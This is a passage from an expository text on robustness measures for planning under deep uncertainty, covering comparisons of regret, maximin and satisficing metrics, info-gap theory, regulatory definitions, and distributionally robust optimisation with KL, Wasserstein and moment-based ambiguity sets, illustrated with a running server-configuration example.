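Another was Lake Como in Italy, where the operators decide each day how much water to release. They want to store snowmelt for summer irrigation, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the city of Como. The researchers scored 19 release policies under 28 climate scenarios for 2096 to 2100, with separate scores for flooding (the share of days with the lake below the flood level) and irrigation (the average share of each day's demand that the policy met).

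The last problem was flood planning for the Waas, a hypothetical river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. It had 11 long-term plans and 3,000 scenarios, which combined different climates, land uses, dike strengths and damage estimates. The scores measured flood damage and casualties.

For each pair of measures, McPhail and colleagues calculated the percentage of pairs of options that both measures ranked the same way. Adelaide has 2,556 pairs of options, Como has 171 and the Waas has 55.

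| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and its 90th-percentile form | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Laplace's rule and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and Laplace's rule | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
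| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Laplace's rule and undesirable deviations | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |
| Laplace's rule and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

Averaging and minimax regret agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every case. Maximin also agreed with both of them most of the time, except in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of 0% in the worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal while the other measures still ranked them differently. Much of the low agreement there therefore comes from ties and is not evidence that maximin reversed the order. It does show that maximin is little help to a planner when most of the options fail completely in the worst scenario.

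Peakedness agreed least with the other metrics. It divides the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a plan's results by the distance between the 25th and 75th, so it measures the shape of the distribution but not whether the results are good.

The oddest figures are for irrigation at Lake Como, where undesirable deviations agreed with the measures of level on only 6% to 22% of pairs, so the ranking was close to reversed. McPhail and colleagues attribute this to snow. All the climate projections for the region show less water in summer, but the timing differs between scenarios, and the policies hedge against shortage in different ways. The policies' results therefore deviate from the median by very different amounts.

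Across all the cases, the summary step explained most of the disagreement between the measures. Two measures mostly agreed when both ended in a mean, a sum or a single figure, unless they used opposite ends of the distribution, as maximin and maximax do.

Two measures can agree on almost every pair of plans and still select different plans. If they differed only in how they ordered the top two of the 72 Adelaide plans, they would agree on more than 99.9% of pairs, but the city would build a different plan depending on which measure it used.

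### When the measure guides the search

In those tests the options were fixed in advance. Designers often also use a measure of robustness to search for new options, and the measure then affects which options they find as well as how they rank them. *How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) examined this with a model of European electricity generation. The European Union aimed to cut carbon emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020 and to get at least 20% of its energy from renewable sources. In many simulated futures its emissions trading scheme did not reach the targets, so the researchers looked for the conditions that should trigger extra action, such as subsidies for sustainable generation or the forced closure of fossil-fuel plants.

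They ran the search once for each of five robustness measures, using a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. The algorithm tested every candidate policy in 500 scenarios drawn from 46 uncertain inputs. Two of the measures were the worst case and the mean-variance ratio. The other three each kept the mean as a separate objective alongside undesirable deviations, skewness or peakedness.

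The worst-case search produced the policies with the least bad worst result, but they did poorly in the other scenarios. The mean-variance search produced a single policy that was at least as good as every other on costs, emissions and renewables. The policies from the search that combined the mean with peakedness were nearly as good. Peakedness did badly at Adelaide and Como because it was used alone there, and it is probably harmless when the search also maximises the mean.

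These results come from one run per measure, and Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt caution that repeated runs would be needed for confidence because a genetic algorithm is partly random. The success of the mean-variance ratio may also be specific to this model, in which the policies that achieved the most renewable generation also tended to be the cheapest in nearly every scenario, so good performance rarely conflicted with consistent performance. In a conference abstract with the same title, Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2015) reported initial results for flood plans on a fictitious Dutch river, where a measure of the same type led to very risk-averse plans.

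### Good enough in how many conditions?

An operator that only needs to reach a target (satisficing) can count the conditions in which each option reaches it. Planners call this Starr's domain criterion. Strictly, the criterion measures the fraction of the space of possible futures in which an option reaches the target, but analysts usually approximate this with the fraction of their scenarios in which it does.

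With a pass mark of 40 tasks, B passes in all three conditions, while A and C each pass in two. Other pass marks give other results:

| Pass mark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B goes from first place to last when the mark rises from 40 to 60. At 40, A and C tie, although in adverse conditions C falls short by 5 tasks and A by 20. The mark therefore needs a justification from outside the analysis, such as a contract, a law or a physical limit. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt left satisficing measures out of their comparison partly because a user-chosen threshold adds another uncertainty.

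An operator can also set the threshold on regret. With a maximum of 10 tasks, C passes in all three conditions, A in two and B in one. Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, often uses regret to judge what is good enough. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy, in which analysts compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They computed each policy's regret in scenarios built from 1,611 combinations of model parameters. They concluded that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and the new technologies became cheaper with scale or easier to judge with experience.

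The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad raise two problems for this approach. One is that counting scenarios looks like assigning probabilities, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. If each scenario counts equally, the share of scenarios passed is the probability of passing under Laplace's rule, and both depend on how the operator divides the possibilities into scenarios. They think this problem may be answerable. An operator that has probabilities can use them as weights. With the figures from the running example, A and C then pass with probability 0.9 and B with probability 1.

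The other problem is to explain why anyone should settle for good enough in many scenarios rather than try to do as well as possible in them. Mogensen and Thorstad's answer draws on approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. If each scenario is a voter that approves every option that does well enough in it, satisficing selects the option with the most approvals. One attraction is that a single scenario with enormous gains cannot outvote all the others, as it can in an average. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether those gains are real and worth having.

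Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, compared two satisficing measures with two regret measures for water utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. The utilities could restrict demand during a drought, transfer water between themselves, save money against lost revenue or buy insurance. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, report that the utilities required reliability above 99%, restrictions in fewer than 20% of years, and a limit on worst-case costs. Only one of the four measures selected a plan that met these requirements. That measure counted the futures in which a plan met all of them together.

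That measure had an advantage, since the researchers had built the requirements into it. The failure of the other three is more informative because it shows that a plan can have low regret on every objective and still fall short of 99% reliability. The study also found that growth in demand had more effect than the climate on whether plans succeeded. An analyst who had varied only the climate would have evaluated plans over the wrong set of futures, whichever measure she used.

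### How wrong the estimate can be

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a form of satisficing called info-gap decision theory. It is for operators that have a best guess about conditions but do not know how far off it may be. The operator sets a requirement r, starts at the best guess, and lets the set of possible conditions grow until it contains one in which the option misses the requirement. The distance covered is the option's robustness:

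robustness of x = the largest α for which u(x, s) ≥ r for every s within distance α of the best guess

In the running example, let q again be the probability of adverse conditions and 1 − q the probability of expected conditions. The average number of tasks is then 90 − 70q for A, 55 − 10q for B and 80 − 45q for C. The table gives the highest q at which each configuration still meets a required average. If the best guess for q is 0.1, a configuration's robustness is its figure in the table minus 0.1.

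| Required average | A | B | C | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 | B |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 | C |
| 70 | 0.29 | Never meets it | 0.22 | A |

Any of the three can be the most robust. A modest requirement favours B, because its performance hardly changes with q. A demanding requirement favours A, because only A exceeds it by a wide margin at the best guess for q.

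Critics have called info-gap a version of maximin. Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the operator needs an average of 70 and believes that q is between 0.1 and 0.5. Maximin over that range still picks C, although no configuration guarantees 70 there. Info-gap picks A, because A delivers 70 over a wider range of q than C does. Ben-Haim adds that an operator with no idea how large q might be has no range to apply maximin to, but may still know what result it needs. He grants that an observer could describe the choice of A as maximin by supposing that the operator believed q lay in a narrower range, but the operator can't adopt a belief just because it makes the answer acceptable.

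A more serious objection is that info-gap ignores what happens beyond the first failure. Sniedovich (2009), in *A critique of Info-Gap's robustness model*, argues that it measures only local robustness, around a single estimate. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), on his website, contains an example in which info-gap ranks one decision as more robust than another, even though the first fails over most of the range of possible conditions and the second succeeds over most of it.

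This can happen with a server whose load is estimated at 100 requests a second but could be anything up to 1,000. One configuration works only between 80 and 120. Another fails only between 110 and 115, because of a quirk in how it allocates memory. Info-gap gives the first a robustness of 20 and the second a robustness of 10, although the first works over 4% of the range and the second over 99.5%.

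Ben-Haim denies that the method is local. He says that an info-gap model is a family of nested sets, usually without an upper limit, and that the analysis does not assume the best guess is right but measures how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. This is a fair answer to the objection that the method examines only small errors, since an option's robustness can be as large as its performance allows. It does not resolve the problem in the server example, because the calculation still stops at the first failure and ignores every load beyond it. Ben-Haim also accepts that a different best guess will usually change the decision. If the guess in the server example had been 500, the first configuration would have failed at once.

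How much info-gap leaves out depends on how performance changes with distance. In the table above, the averages only fall as q rises, so an option that misses its requirement at one value of q also misses it at every higher value, and info-gap leaves out no successes. Ben-Haim cites theorems showing that, under certain conditions, any change that makes an option more robust also makes it more likely to meet the requirement. Where those conditions hold, an operator can use info-gap to maximise the chance of success without knowing that chance.

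McPhail and colleagues excluded info-gap from their tests because it is a local measure, which they consider unsuited to deep uncertainty. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. An operator unsure about both memory prices and load has to decide how large an error in one is equivalent to a given error in the other, and that decision can change how the options rank.

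### What machine-learning researchers and regulators mean

In machine learning, "robust" often means that small changes to an input do not change the output. An image classifier is robust in this sense if no pixel change smaller than a set size makes it give a different answer. Like info-gap's definition, this one uses the distance from a starting point to the first failure, but here the starting point is a real image rather than a guess. Testing only small changes to that image is reasonable if the worry is an attacker who makes tiny edits, but it does not show how the classifier will perform on images from a new hospital or a new camera.

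To measure robustness to a distribution shift, researchers compare a model's accuracy before and after the shift. They may report the accuracy after the shift or the size of the drop, and these can favour different models. Suppose model A completes 90 tasks in expected conditions and 70 in shifted conditions, while model B completes 55 and 50. An operator that chose B for its smaller drop would get 20 fewer tasks completed in shifted conditions.

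Researchers also call a system robust if its results stay consistent when they retrain it from a different random starting point or give it the same request several times. The scenarios here are the runs, and the summary is how much the results vary between them. A model can be consistent by making the same mistake on every run, so accuracy needs to be measured too.

*Beyond Generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) covers these uses with one definition: robustness is a relation between a target, which is supposed to stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. In the image example, the target is the model's answer and the modifier is the pixels. On this account, a claim that a model is "robust" is incomplete unless it names both.

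Legal and official definitions are looser. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Many machine-learning papers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to cause mistakes, but Article 15 puts this under cybersecurity.

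The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows an international standard in defining robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Read literally, this favours B, which loses only 10 tasks between expected and adverse conditions. But the framework also calls for a system to limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting, which depends on how bad the results are, not how much they vary. Neither text specifies which scenarios to include or how to combine them, so two operators could comply in good faith and install different configurations.

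### Which measure suits which loss

McPhail and colleagues advise planners to begin with the kind of loss they face. A city's water supply must above all meet demand, so a pass/fail measure fits. If the city also fears spending too much on plants it turns out not to need, regret fits better, because it measures the overspending directly. For a stream restoration with a fixed budget, where more ecological benefit is better, the planner can use the performance figures as they are.

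The choice of scenarios depends on how bad a failure would be. A city left without water is serious enough to justify focusing on the most extreme scenarios, but a disappointing stream restoration is not.

The same reasoning applies to the operator choosing between A, B and C. If a contract imposes one fixed penalty for completing fewer than 40 tasks, missing by 1 costs as much as missing by 20, so counting passes loses no relevant information. If every uncompleted task costs the same, an average is the natural summary, and a pass mark would discard most of the information in the table. Measures of spread make sense when variation itself causes problems, for example because customers plan their work around a steady output. Even then, the operator should also consider how many tasks each configuration completes, or it may choose the one that reliably completes only 10.

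Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt recommend using several measures together, as do Kwakkel and Haasnoot. This takes little extra work once the table exists, and it shows which choices depend on the definition of robustness. But it doesn't settle what to do when the measures disagree, and people can wait for the results and then adopt whichever measure supports the option they already preferred. An operator can guard against this by writing down the kind of loss it faces before computing any scores.

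Many operators face more than one kind of loss and can apply the measures in sequence. An operator that earns money on every task but must also meet a contractual minimum could discard any configuration that falls below the minimum in some condition, then pick the remaining one with the highest expected performance. With a minimum of 30 tasks, B and C remain, and the operator installs C because it averages 71.5 tasks to B's 53. With a minimum of 40, only B remains, so the operator gains 10 tasks of guaranteed output but completes 18.5 fewer on average.

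## Sets of possible distributions and how the worst one is found

The operator in the running example has three columns and can check each one. Many operators instead face quantities, such as server load or a patient's blood pressure, that can take too many values for each to have its own column. They have to describe the possibilities with a rule, and they need a way to find the worst case it allows.

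### From possible values to possible distributions

Robust optimisation describes the possibilities as a set of values. The problem is usually stated for losses, so lower is better:

minimise over x: max over z in U of ℓ(x, z)

Here x is the configuration, z is one possible value of the uncertain quantities, U is the set of values the operator wants protection against, and ℓ(x, z) is the resulting loss. This is the minimax rule again, with possibly infinitely many columns. Soyster proposed it in 1973, but few people took it up until the late 1990s.

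Suppose two customers will each send between 50 and 150 requests a second. In the worst case both send 150, so the operator buys capacity for 300. The operator could buy less by assuming that only a limited number of quantities reach their extremes together, an approach called budgeted uncertainty.

If the set U contains the true value with a probability of 95%, the loss stays at or below the computed worst case with at least that probability, so U does not have to include every conceivable value. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that robust optimisation treats all the values inside the set alike, which can make it too conservative. For example, the operator buys capacity for 300 requests even if the two customers peak together only once in a century.

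Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) protects against a set of distributions instead of a set of values:

minimise over x: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, z)]

𝒫 is the ambiguity set, P is one distribution in it, and E_P is the average under P. The outer minimisation is the operator's choice. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation nature's subproblem, where "nature" is an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities. This is the rule Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from their axioms, restated for losses. DRO researchers have added ways to build 𝒫 from data and to solve the inner maximisation when z can take infinitely many values.

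As with Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors, a set containing only one distribution gives the expected-value rule, and the set of all distributions on U gives the pure worst case, which here is robust optimisation. The useful sets lie between these extremes.

### Fixing the mean and variance

In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a seller should order if she knows only the mean and variance of demand. Many researchers regard his paper as the first on DRO. His ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance, which are examples of moments.

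Suppose an operator knows only that a server's load averages 100 requests a second. The server is overloaded at 400 or more. In the worst distribution, the server is idle three quarters of the time and receives exactly 400 requests a second for the remaining quarter, so the probability of overload is 25%.

No distribution with a mean of 100 is worse. If z is the load, the straight line z/400 is never below 0, and it is at least 1 whenever the server is overloaded. Its average is therefore at least the probability of overload. That average is 100/400 under every distribution with a mean of 100, so the probability of overload can't exceed 25%.

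This argument is an example of duality, the main tool for solving nature's subproblem. The direct problem has an unknown probability for every possible load. The dual problem is to find the lowest line that stays on or above the loss at every load, and a line has only two unknown coefficients. Under mild conditions, the two problems have the same answer. If the operator also knows the variance, it can use a parabola instead of a line.

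With a standard deviation of 50, the worst-case probability of overload drops from 25% to 1/37, or about 2.7%. In this worst distribution, the load is 400 in one of every 37 seconds, on average, and about 92 in the others.

No real server is likely to behave like that. Moment sets include such distributions because very different patterns of load can share a mean and a variance. More data gives the operator a better estimate of the two moments, but it does not remove these distributions or shrink the set to a single one. Analysts can exclude the oddest cases by requiring the distribution to have a single peak. They can also allow for error in the estimated moments. Delage and Ye showed in 2010 how to choose a region around the estimated mean and covariance so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

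### Total variation: moving probability

Alternatively, the set can include every distribution within some radius of the nominal one. The operator can reduce the radius as data accumulates.

The simplest measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals the smallest share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows any distribution that can be reached by moving up to 10% of the probability from some conditions to others. This suits an operator who thinks that some fraction of its cases may come from an unknown source, which is how the statistician Peter Huber modelled contaminated data in the 1960s.

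Nature moves probability from the conditions where a configuration does best to those where it does worst. For all three configurations in the running example, that means from expected to adverse conditions. If r is the probability moved, A loses 90 − 20 = 70 tasks for each unit of r, B loses 10 and C loses 45. The worst expected performance is:

- A: 79 − 70r
- B: 53 − 10r
- C: 71.5 − 45r

These formulas hold up to r = 0.7, when expected conditions have no probability left to move. A ranks first until r = 0.3, where A and C both average 58 tasks. C then ranks first until r is about 0.53, where C and B both average 47.7, and B ranks first after that. At r = 0.9 all the probability is on adverse conditions, so the rule is equivalent to maximin.

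The first switch comes at a radius of 0.3, which allows the probability of adverse conditions to reach 0.4, four times the operator's estimate.

Total variation does not measure how different two cases are. Moving some probability from a load of 100 requests a second to 101 uses as much of the radius as moving the same amount to 10,000. If loads have no upper limit and losses grow without limit as the load increases, the worst expected loss is infinite at any radius above zero.

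Analysts often avoid this by allowing only distributions made up of cases that the nominal distribution contains. The worst expected loss is then r times the largest loss among those cases, plus 1 − r times the average loss over the highest-loss 1 − r fraction of them. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk.

### KL and other divergences: reweighting the cases on record

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from the nominal distribution P₀ is

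KL(P, P₀) = Σₛ P(s) · log( P(s) / P₀(s) )

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities, it treats making a rare condition common as a large change. Raising a condition's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.02 if the other conditions keep their relative shares. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.101 gives about 0.37. In total variation, both changes have size 0.1.

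If P₀(s) is zero and P(s) is not, the ratio P(s)/P₀(s) is infinite, and so is the divergence. Every distribution in a KL ball (the set of distributions within a given KL radius) therefore gives zero probability to any condition that the nominal distribution excludes, however large the radius. If the operator's logs included no adverse weeks, a nominal distribution estimated directly from them would give adverse conditions zero probability. A is better than B and C in both remaining columns, so KL-based DRO would pick A at every radius. Similarly, a KL ball around a dataset of 1,000 patient records contains only reweighted versions of those records.

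The worst distribution in a KL ball can be found by adjusting a single number. If c(s) is the loss under condition s and ρ is the ball's radius, the worst distribution is the P that maximizes E_P[c] subject to KL(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

First, put a price λ > 0 on divergence. For any P in the ball, ρ − KL(P, P₀) is at least zero, so adding λ times that amount cannot lower the total:

E_P[c] ≤ λρ + ( E_P[c] − λ · KL(P, P₀) )

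Next, find the P that makes the expression in the outer brackets as large as possible. The candidate is the nominal distribution with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the loss:

P_λ(s) = P₀(s) · exp(c(s)/λ) / M, where M = E_P₀[exp(c/λ)]

Dividing by M makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

c(s) = λ · log M + λ · log( P_λ(s) / P₀(s) )

Substitute this for c in the bracketed expression. The terms containing P₀ cancel, which leaves

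E_P[c] − λ · KL(P, P₀) = λ · log M − λ · KL(P, P_λ)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest when P = P_λ, where it equals λ · log M. So for any positive λ, every distribution in the ball has an expected loss of at most λρ + λ · log M.

The last step is to choose the λ that makes this limit as low as possible:

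worst expected loss = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ · log E_P₀[exp(c/λ)] }

This is an equality because one value of λ usually puts P_λ on the edge of the ball, where KL(P_λ, P₀) = ρ. At that value, P_λ belongs to the ball and its expected loss equals the upper bound. If the ball is large enough to include a distribution that puts all the probability on the worst condition, the expression instead falls towards the largest loss as λ approaches zero.

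A's loss is the number of tasks it leaves undone, which is 10 in expected conditions, 30 in shifted and 80 in adverse. With a radius of 0.15, the expression is 38.6 at λ = 100, 34.5 at λ = 50 and 39.4 at λ = 25. The minimum is very close to λ = 50, so A completes at least 65.5 tasks on average under every distribution in the ball. The worst distribution has probabilities of about 0.50 for expected conditions, 0.21 for shifted and 0.29 for adverse. C's worst average at the same radius is about 62.6, so A is still the choice.

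The formula requires the average of exp(c/λ) to be finite. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) applies the same dual step to KL balls around statistical models with uncertain parameters, and assumes this average is finite for every exponent. A list of three conditions always satisfies the assumption, but losses from floods or market crashes may not. If losses follow a power law, with extreme values only moderately rarer than large ones, the average is infinite at every λ. The worst expected loss is then infinite at any radius above zero, because moving a little probability to ever more extreme losses adds very little divergence.

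KL belongs to a family of measures that depend on the ratio P(s)/P₀(s), called φ-divergences. Another member is the chi-squared divergence, the nominal average of (P(s)/P₀(s) − 1)². For radii that are not too large, it has a simple worst case:

worst expected loss = nominal mean of the loss + √r × nominal standard deviation of the loss

A's loss has a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of about 21.2, while C's has a mean of 28.5 and a standard deviation of 14.5. A's worst expected loss therefore grows faster with the radius. This rule favours steady configurations, as does the mean-variance measure that planners use. But that measure divides one quantity by the other, while this rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, which makes it much harder for a configuration with consistently high losses to rank first.

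*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) derives a dual for general φ-divergences, with two variables instead of one. For the group of divergences that includes chi-squared, the worst distribution gives no weight to cases with losses below a cutoff set by the second variable. With KL, every case keeps some weight because the exponential of a loss is always positive.

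The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping them gives the set of distributions with KL(P₀, P) ≤ r. These must give some probability to every case on record, but they can give up to 1 − e^(−r) of the total probability to cases that nobody has seen, which is about 9.5% when r is 0.1. When there are finitely many possible cases and P₀ is the record of past data, these are the distributions that make the observed data at least as likely as some chosen level, and r sets that level.

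### Wasserstein distance: moving cases to new values

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far cases move. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it travels. If an operator sets the radius to 10 requests a second, the set includes a distribution in which every recorded load is 10 higher and one in which 1% of the loads are 1,000 higher. The higher loads don't have to appear in the logs.

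The operator first has to choose a distance between cases. In the running example, suppose that shifted conditions are one step from expected conditions and one step from adverse conditions, and that expected and adverse are two steps apart. Moving probability from shifted to adverse conditions lowers A's average by 50 tasks per unit of probability per step, while moving it from expected to adverse lowers the average by only 35. To find the worst distribution, we therefore move probability out of shifted conditions first. At a radius of 0.2, the result is 0.7 expected and 0.3 adverse, and A averages 69 tasks. At the same radius in total variation, the probability would come from expected conditions instead, and A would average 65.

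The dual again uses a price λ, this time for each unit of distance:

worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E_P₀[ max over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ · d(z, ẑ) ) ] }

Here ẑ is a recorded case from the nominal distribution, d(z, ẑ) is the distance from it to z, and ℓ(z) is the loss on z of the configuration under consideration. For each ẑ, the worst case is the z with the highest loss after subtracting a penalty for its distance from ẑ.

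This formula connects DRO to regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated models to reduce overfitting. Suppose the loss never rises by more than L per unit of distance, and set λ = L. No move is then worth its price, so every case stays where it is and the expression equals Lr plus the nominal expected loss. Since the minimum over λ cannot be higher than this,

worst expected loss ≤ nominal expected loss + r · L

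Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, scores each input by multiplying its features by weights and adding the results. Its loss rises by at most 1 when the score changes by 1, and moving the input by one unit of ordinary (Euclidean) distance changes the score by at most the length of the weight vector. L is therefore the length of the weight vector, and the upper bound is the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights. Many practitioners already add such a penalty, and this result partly explains why it helps, since a model's predictions change less when its inputs move if its weights are smaller.

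For logistic regression, the bound is exact if inputs can take any value and labels stay fixed. Kuhn and colleagues report similar results for many other linear prediction models, including some with nonconvex losses. The equality requires moves along which the loss keeps rising at a rate of L or close to it. If inputs have natural limits, as a pixel's brightness does, those moves may not exist, and the true worst case can be lower than the formula gives. An operator who relied on the penalty would still be protected, but possibly more than intended.

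The choice of distance also determines which shifts the set leaves out. If the operator forbids changes to labels, the set contains no label shift, because each label keeps its nominal share. If changing a label adds little distance, the set can include distributions in which correct records have become wrong ones, and a model trained against those distributions may learn very little. When groups are far apart, changing their mix adds a lot of distance, so the set may leave out such changes even if they are common in practice.

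The version above is the 1-Wasserstein distance, and other versions treat long moves differently. The 2-Wasserstein distance squares the distance moved, so one long move counts more than many short ones of the same total length. The ∞-Wasserstein version lets every case move by up to the radius but no further, which matches the machine-learning idea of robustness to small changes in an input.

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal studied an investor who is unsure about the distribution of returns. They found that as the radius of the Wasserstein ball grows without limit, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all the assets, a rule of thumb that many investors already follow.

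### Mixtures of known groups

Sometimes the operator knows how conditions differ but not how common each kind will be. It can then define the ambiguity set as all mixtures of a few known distributions:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

The weights w are the groups' shares, which cannot be negative and must add up to one. If any shares are possible, the worst distribution puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss. The operator therefore chooses the configuration with the lowest average loss on its worst group, which machine-learning researchers call group DRO. The earlier system that handles 95% of requests correctly for one group of users and 55% for another has a worst expected accuracy of 55%. If the columns of the running example are the groups, this rule is maximin, and the operator chooses B.

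The operator can often put limits on the shares. If it is confident that the second group will send between 20% and 50% of the requests, the worst accuracy rises to 75%. It could also put a divergence ball around its best estimate of the shares. Hanasusanto and co-workers did this with a form of the chi-squared divergence in a model of product demand with several peaks.

These sets can represent very large changes in the mix of groups, which a small KL or Wasserstein ball would exclude. But they keep each group's own distribution fixed. If a hospital defines its groups by patients' age and then buys a new scanner that alters every image, no mixture of the groups' original distributions will describe the new images.

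Uncertainty can also be about how quantities vary together. Suppose two backup servers each fail on 5% of days. If the failures are independent, both servers fail on 0.25% of days. If the operator doesn't know how the failures are related, both servers could fail on as many as 5% of days, because the worst distribution keeps each server's failure rate the same but makes the failures coincide. If a single failure is enough to cause trouble, the failures never coincide in the worst distribution, and there is trouble on 10% of days.

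### Radii on different scales

The running example shows how much the meaning of a radius depends on the distance measure. For four of the sets, the table gives the radius at which the choice changes and the radius at which the set first includes a distribution with all its probability on adverse conditions.

| Distance | A to C | C to B | All weight on adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
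| KL divergence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.26 | 2.74 | 9.00 |
| 1-Wasserstein, in steps | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.60 |

The order is A, C, B in every row, because a larger set always allows the worst distribution to put more weight on adverse conditions. But with a radius of 1, an operator would install B under total variation or KL, C under Wasserstein, and A under chi-squared. A radius is therefore meaningless until the operator has specified the distance, and for Wasserstein also the units. An operator can compare settings by checking whether the worst distribution each one produces is believable.

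### What computation can and cannot handle

With a short list of configurations, the operator can find the worst distribution in the set for each one and compare the resulting expected losses. If the set is defined by total variation distance, finding the worst distribution only requires sorting the conditions by loss. If it is defined by KL divergence, it requires a search over one number.

When a configuration has many adjustable settings, the operator cannot try every combination, and duality becomes more useful. It turns the inner maximisation into a minimisation over λ, so the operator can minimise over the settings and λ together. If the loss is convex in the settings (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the combined KL problem is also convex, and standard methods can find its best solution.

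*Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) rewrites KL problems as exponential-cone programs, a standard form that specialised software can solve. The method also covers problems with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a plant, if the losses are linear or the maximum of several linear functions. These decisions make the problem harder because the software may have to search many combinations, and in bad cases the solving time grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

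Wasserstein problems require a separate search for the most damaging way to move each recorded case. Researchers at first turned these problems into nonconvex ones, which they could only approach with general search methods. Work published in 2018 showed that many of them have exact convex forms with finitely many variables. These convex forms work well if the loss is, for example, the maximum of a few linear functions of the uncertain quantities. A neural network's loss usually has many local peaks, and software generally cannot guarantee that it has found the highest one. If the search misses the worst move, the computed worst case is less severe than the true one.

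Wasserstein distances can be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that computing the 2-Wasserstein distance between a continuous distribution and one with only two possible values is #P-hard, which means that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A practical substitute is the Gelbrich distance, which is much easier to compute because it compares only means and covariances. It is never larger than the 2-Wasserstein distance, so a Gelbrich ball contains every distribution in the Wasserstein ball of the same radius. If the operator uses the Gelbrich ball, it is still protected against all of those distributions but has to guard against extra ones too.

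Additional information can make the problem harder too. Sets that use third or higher moments generally lead to NP-hard problems, for which no known method is fast in every case, although analysts can often compute good approximations. Information about pairs of quantities can also add difficulty. For example, an operator might know how often each combination of failures occurs for many pairs of servers. Even checking whether any joint distribution fits all those figures is NP-complete, and therefore also NP-hard.

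The worst expected loss over a set of distributions may sometimes be easier to compute than the expected loss under a single distribution. Computing an expected loss exactly requires an integral over all the uncertain quantities, which is provably hard even for some very simple losses and distributions. A moment set can avoid this integral because the dual uses only the known means and variances.

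Where exact methods fail, the operator can use the scenario approach: draw a random sample of scenarios and choose the configuration with the best worst case in the sample. If the problem is convex and has n adjustable settings, then with N sampled scenarios, the average chance that a new scenario is worse than the computed worst case is at most (n + 1)/(N + 1). For nine settings and 999 scenarios, that is 1%. This bound holds only if the new scenario comes from the same source as the sample, so it doesn't apply to a sample of last year's logs after a distribution shift.

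## Worst-case loss or worst-case regret over a set of distributions

An operator that has settled on an ambiguity set still has to decide what to measure over it. DRO compares configurations by their expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. The operator can instead compare them by expected regret, which is the gap between a configuration's expected loss under a distribution P and the lowest expected loss that any available configuration achieves under the same P:

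minimise over x: max over P in 𝒫 of { E_P[ℓ(x, z)] − min over y of E_P[ℓ(y, z)] }

In the running example, take a total-variation radius of 0.5, so that up to half of the probability can move between conditions.

| Configuration | Worst expected performance | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 5 |
| B | 48 | 35 |
| C | 49 | 10 |

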